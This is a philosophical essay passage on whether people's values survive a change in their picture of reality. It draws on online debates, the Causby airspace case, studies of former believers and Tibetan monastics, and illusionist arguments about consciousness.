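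People have learned the same physics without crashing. Wei Dai's explanation is that in our everyday picture, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" are basic kinds of thing, and pain is rather like a label attached to a person. Physics includes no such labels. To face the crisis fully, we would have to restate our values in terms of physics, and we have little idea how. Instead, he suggested, people go on valuing things in the everyday picture and use physics only where it improves a prediction. A doctor planning radiotherapy, for example, needs physics to work out what the beam will do to a tumor, but she can want her patient to be free of pain without knowing which patterns of particles pain consists of.

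Wei Dai thought this was clever but doubted that it would work forever. Someone who believes that everybody's vote should count equally doesn't currently need to define a person in physical terms. If people could copy their minds onto computers, she would have to decide whether someone with a thousand copies was entitled to a thousand votes. Dai also took seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, in which case people would have good reason to feel that nothing matters.

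One commenter replied that values stated in the everyday picture are already about the world, because the world produces that picture through our senses and learning. On this view, every arrangement of particles has the value we would give to the picture it produces in us. But that makes our valuation correct even when the picture is mistaken. Ben's performance leads Anna to picture him as loving, so it would have the same value as real love.

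### A new theory of familiar things

Students don't usually finish a course in quantum mechanics with different friends or a different taste in art. On Wei Dai's account, these values stay the same because the students never restated them in terms of quantum mechanics. Both views of core values can also explain this, as they can the physics reader's recovery.

Richard Ngo was less confident that values survive a better understanding of the world. In *which values are stable under ontology*, he argued that human values grow out of rules of thumb for satisfying inborn drives, which evolved as proxies for reproductive success. These rules tend to rely on messy concepts. Someone might value not betting, then learn that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. She can't avoid all such bets, so it is unclear how she should now act on that value.

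A commenter objected that betting in the ordinary sense, with high risks and high rewards, is still different from buying groceries. That seems right, and it shows a way many values could survive a change in someone's picture of reality. The new theory stretched the word "betting", but it didn't remove what bothered the person about casinos, so she can go back to that.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, generalized this reply. He argued that if someone learns that a thing she valued isn't what she thought, either she valued it so firmly that she will refuse to change her mind, or she valued something that went along with it, or she valued it only as a means. In each case her real values are intact. He pointed out that we didn't stop valuing people when we learned that they are collections of atoms and not immortal souls.

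The historical evidence that people keep their values when their picture of reality changes is weaker than it looks. One reply is that medieval believers in the soul mostly kept that belief until they died, and the people who replaced them had grown up with a different idea of a human being. A society can go on valuing people through such a change even if few individuals ever had to keep that value while their own beliefs changed.

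Ruthenis also suggested that we might define values as whatever survives a change of ontology. No convert could then count as evidence against his view, because anything she stopped caring about would, by definition, not have been a value. Ziz's picture of a fixed core has the same weakness.

### When the old concept runs out

Sotala's example of land ownership involves a different kind of change. The airplane raised a question about ownership that people had never needed to answer, rather than showing that land was made of something surprising or didn't exist. Landowners had in effect been thinking in two dimensions, and the rule that ownership extended upwards without limit caused no problems while nobody could fly.

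Thomas Causby, the landowner in the 1946 case, raised chickens next to an airfield in North Carolina. Military planes coming in to land passed 83 feet above his property, and about 150 of his chickens died after flying into walls in fright. The Supreme Court rejected the old rule. Justice William Douglas wrote that the rule would expose the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. But the Court also held that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above his land as he can use in connection with it, and that the government had to compensate Causby.

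The Court therefore looked at what people wanted from land and from flight, much as Sotala's account would predict. They apparently wanted live chickens, quiet nights and practical air travel. Sotala could say that people wanted these for the feelings they bring, and nothing in the case rules that out. The existing aims excluded ownership up to the stars and flights just above the barn, but they didn't imply a particular height for the boundary, and the Court declined to name one.

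Sometimes the old aims leave even more undecided. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who both object to coercion, then come to think of a mind as a collection of smaller agents and must decide whether one part coerces the others when it makes them feel guilty. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, and keeps forcing herself to behave well. The other decides that inner coercion is wrong too, and lets her conscience control her less. They started with nearly the same value and learned the same thing, so if neither made a mistake, their old value didn't determine whether inner coercion is wrong.

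### Losing God

Wei Dai compares a godless world to the old one with zero gods, but this leaves out what God did for a believer's other values. Ruthenis compared a believer who loses her faith to a boy who comes home from school expecting a cake and finds that his mother had no time to bake it. The boy still likes cake, and the world has turned out worse than he hoped. But the value of cake doesn't depend on whether this cake exists, while some believers think that honesty is good *because* God wills it. If they stop believing in God, they lose their reason for valuing honesty as well as the thing they worshipped.

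A reply to Wei Dai describes a further problem. Suppose a woman cares about not displeasing God more than about everything else put together. Almost any choice has some tiny chance of displeasing him, so she decides nearly everything on that basis, and her other preferences hardly matter. If she stops believing, she has to decide everything by those other preferences, though she has never had much reason to work out what they are.

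Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared people who were religious, people who had left a religion and people who had never had one. *Religious residue* reports three studies, with 3,071, 1,626 and 31,604 participants, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. People who had left a religion differed from both other groups in how they thought, felt and behaved, and they were still fairly likely to do things like volunteering. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, they occupy a "psychological middle ground" but act more like religious people than like those who were never religious.

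This is good evidence that much of a religious person's outlook can outlast her religious identity, but not that belief has no effect on feelings. People can leave a church because of a quarrel or a move and still believe in God, in which case their picture of reality hasn't changed. Those who left were also somewhere in the middle emotionally, so either their feelings had changed or they had always felt differently from committed believers. And a woman who keeps volunteering at a soup kitchen after losing her faith might do so because she enjoys the company or because she wants hungry people to eat.

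Some intuitions about religion persist even in people who don't believe. Bownds (2025), in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal*, describes research by Gervais and colleagues, who studied 3,804 people in eight mostly secular countries. They relied on an earlier finding that people more readily call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad. Participants, even the atheists, more readily called a side effect intentional when it was a rise in atheism than a rise in religion. Many of those atheists may never have believed, though, so their preference for religion could have come from their culture rather than from a faith they once had.

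The churchgoer who still sings the hymns would be more informative than either study. If she wanted the comfort of feeling that God was near, and singing still gives her that feeling, she has lost nothing she valued for its own sake. But if she wanted God to be near, a moving service could leave her missing him more. Researchers could ask people like her which describes them, but would first need to check that they no longer believed.

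### Monks who deny the self

A person can also lose her belief in a lasting self. Buddhists teach that there is no such self and that fear of death rests on the illusion of one, so those who accept the teaching should be less afraid. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar secular argument. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction about fear by comparing Tibetan monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus in India and Americans.

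The researchers asked 520 people how connected they would be to their future selves and whether they had a core self that never changes. They also measured how much 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, feared death as the destruction of the self. They then asked 1,181 people to imagine having six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. Participants could instead give the dose to a stranger with the same disease, who might gain anything from a month to more than five years.

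| Group | Connected to future self (0–100) | Has an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fears destruction of the self (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| American Christians | 79 (all Americans) | 5.5 (all Americans) | 3.1 | 26% |
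| Nonreligious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 5.5 (all Americans) | 3.3 | 31% |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else. All of those asked rated their connection to themselves in five years at zero, and 95 percent said that the doctrine helped them cope with death. Yet they feared the destruction of the self far more than any other group and were the least willing to give up the medicine. Thirty Buddhist scholars were asked how a good Buddhist should answer, and their average rating for fear was 2.2.

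The result applies only to that one kind of fear. On the whole questionnaire, which also covers concerns such as the effect on one's family and punishment after death, the monastics were no more afraid than most of the other groups. The medicine question was hypothetical, and a monk might think he could do more good with six months than a random stranger could. But the monastics came from two separate monasteries, and their answers about fear are consistent with their answers about the medicine.

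The monastics were much more afraid of death than everyone else. If belief had no influence on this fear, as Sotala's account would suggest, they should have been about as afraid as others. Their doctrine may have unintentionally made them more afraid. Nichols and colleagues suggest that remembering the past and imagining the future gives everyone, including monks, a strong sense of being the same person throughout life. The doctrine may fail to remove that sense but still remove the idea of a self that passes from one life to the next. Death would then end the only self the monks really believe in. People who worry about annihilation may also be more likely to enter a monastery, or monks may think about it more because they study it.

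Most of the evidence here suggests that the monks had not fully absorbed what they said they believed. Buddhist philosophers would not be surprised, because they distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an inborn sense of self that only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study didn't test the people the tradition expects to be unafraid.

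Experience may reduce the fear of death even when doctrine does not. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2016) gave psilocybin, a drug that can dissolve the sense of a separate self, to patients with life-threatening cancer. A single high dose lastingly reduced their anxiety about death. Their mood also improved, which may explain the reduction, so the study doesn't prove that losing the sense of self helped. If losing it did help, the fear depended on a picture of the self after all, though one that the patients could not have changed by argument.

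### Feelings are part of the picture too

Sotala expected core values to survive most changes of ontology because they are about feelings. But feelings are part of an ontology too, just as coins and gods are. Wei Dai included pain and pleasure among the concepts that are hard to translate into a new ontology, and he thought we get by without translating them only because we keep using the everyday picture in which people have them.

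Ngo raised a similar doubt about happiness. He connected it with prediction error, which shrank as Anna came to expect Ben's hug. If happiness is tied to a signal for correcting behavior, producing it on purpose would interfere with acting effectively. A commenter replied that his favorite singers make him happy though he isn't at all surprised by how well they sing. Ngo's deeper worry was that the concept of happiness might not make much sense once we fully understand minds. Someone answered that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, helps to explain what people do. That is a good reason to keep the word, but it doesn't settle whether happiness has the felt quality people seem to want.

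*Phenomenal consciousness* is the supposed quality that makes a pain or the smell of coffee feel like something. Philosophers called *illusionists* deny that it is what it seems to be. Strong illusionists hold that no mental state has this quality and that our brains misrepresent their own states as having it. Weak illusionists hold that it exists but is very different from how it seems when we look inward. Strong illusionism is a minority view, though interest in it has grown.

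In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer assumes that the mind consists entirely of physical processes and argues that both strong and weak illusionism threaten the idea that experiences matter because of how they feel. If strong illusionism is right, felt qualities can't make anything good or bad, because there aren't any. Kammerer gives two arguments that weak illusionism also threatens the idea.

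If introspection misdescribes consciousness, the word "consciousness" can only refer to whichever brain process best matches our introspective reports. Other animals have processes that are similar in some ways and different in others. There may be no fact about whether theirs are similar enough to count as consciousness, only a decision about how to use the word, and an animal's moral standing shouldn't depend on that decision.

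Most people are surer that pain is bad than of almost any other moral claim, because they can see that it is bad just by attending to it. But if introspection is wrong about what pain is, it no longer provides a special justification for believing that pain is bad. Pain may still be bad, but the impression that it is could be mistaken, as other confident moral impressions have been. Many ancient Greeks, for example, were wrongly confident that slavery was acceptable.

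In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night for an hour of the worst possible pain, unable to move, and has completely forgotten it by morning. Almost everyone thinks this is bad because of how it feels. A strong illusionist who agrees has to say that nobody ever feels anything like that. She can then conclude that nothing has value, or that pain is bad in some other way but not as bad as we thought. Or she can deny that the felt quality was ever what made pain bad, but then she has to explain what does. The philosopher Galen Strawson considers strong illusionism monstrous because he thinks it implies that no one has ever really suffered.

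The arguments above concern what is good or bad, but a parallel argument applies to what people want, which is the subject of the felt-state view. Suppose Anna's core value is to feel loved, and she wants the felt quality itself. If strong illusionism is right, no state of hers has ever had that quality. Then for ten years she did not have what she wanted, however warm the evenings seemed. Ben deceived her, and her own introspection was also wrong. A commenter on Ngo's post imagined the extreme case of a robot that cares only about conscious pleasure and pain, and learns that its universe contains neither. Another commenter accepted that this universe is worthless by the robot's own standards.

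The argument doesn't refute the felt-state view, because people can want things that don't exist, but it removes the view's main advantage in this debate. De Blanc's agent could keep a goal about its percepts whatever theory it adopted, but only some theories of the mind include felt qualities. Sotala makes one exception, for people who examine their own minds closely. Illusionism extends that exception to anyone who finds the arguments for it convincing.

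The simplest reply is to reject illusionism. Someone who thinks that consciousness is more than a physical process, and that introspection reveals it as it is, can avoid all of Kammerer's arguments, as he acknowledges. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience without rejecting illusionism, and Kammerer (2024) maintains his position against him in *Sentientism still under threat*. The argument from indeterminacy is mostly about other animals, since there is no doubt about which human brain states people call pain. It would matter to Anna only if she were offered something like a copy of her mind on different hardware. There might then be no fact about whether the copy would feel loved. If so, her wish would no longer apply, as happened with the landowner's rights.

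Some illusionists are more conciliatory, and say they don't deny that people suffer but only offer a different account of what suffering is and why it matters. Anna could then say that she wants *this* state, the one she is in when Ben smiles at her, whatever it turns out to be. That is sensible, and the physics reader said the same about love. But then feelings and external conditions survive a new theory in the same way, when the theory still includes something that plays the old role, so the felt-state view can't claim that only external conditions need translating.

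Sotala could give up felt qualities and say that the subsystems pursue a signal, whether or not it feels like anything. Such a goal would be as safe as the agent's percepts but would no longer be a feeling. This view also fits badly with why people care. Kammerer imagines a twin of Piotr who has the same brain states but no experience, and who still judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop. Some people pity the twin, while others think there is nobody to pity. Those who pity him already believe that a want can matter without a felt quality.

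It is unclear whether people who come to accept illusionism care less about their own pain. Most presumably still ask the dentist for an anesthetic. Perhaps, like the monks, they have not absorbed what they say they believe. Or perhaps their desire was never about the felt quality of pain, and they wanted the pain to stop in whatever sense the twin wants it to stop.
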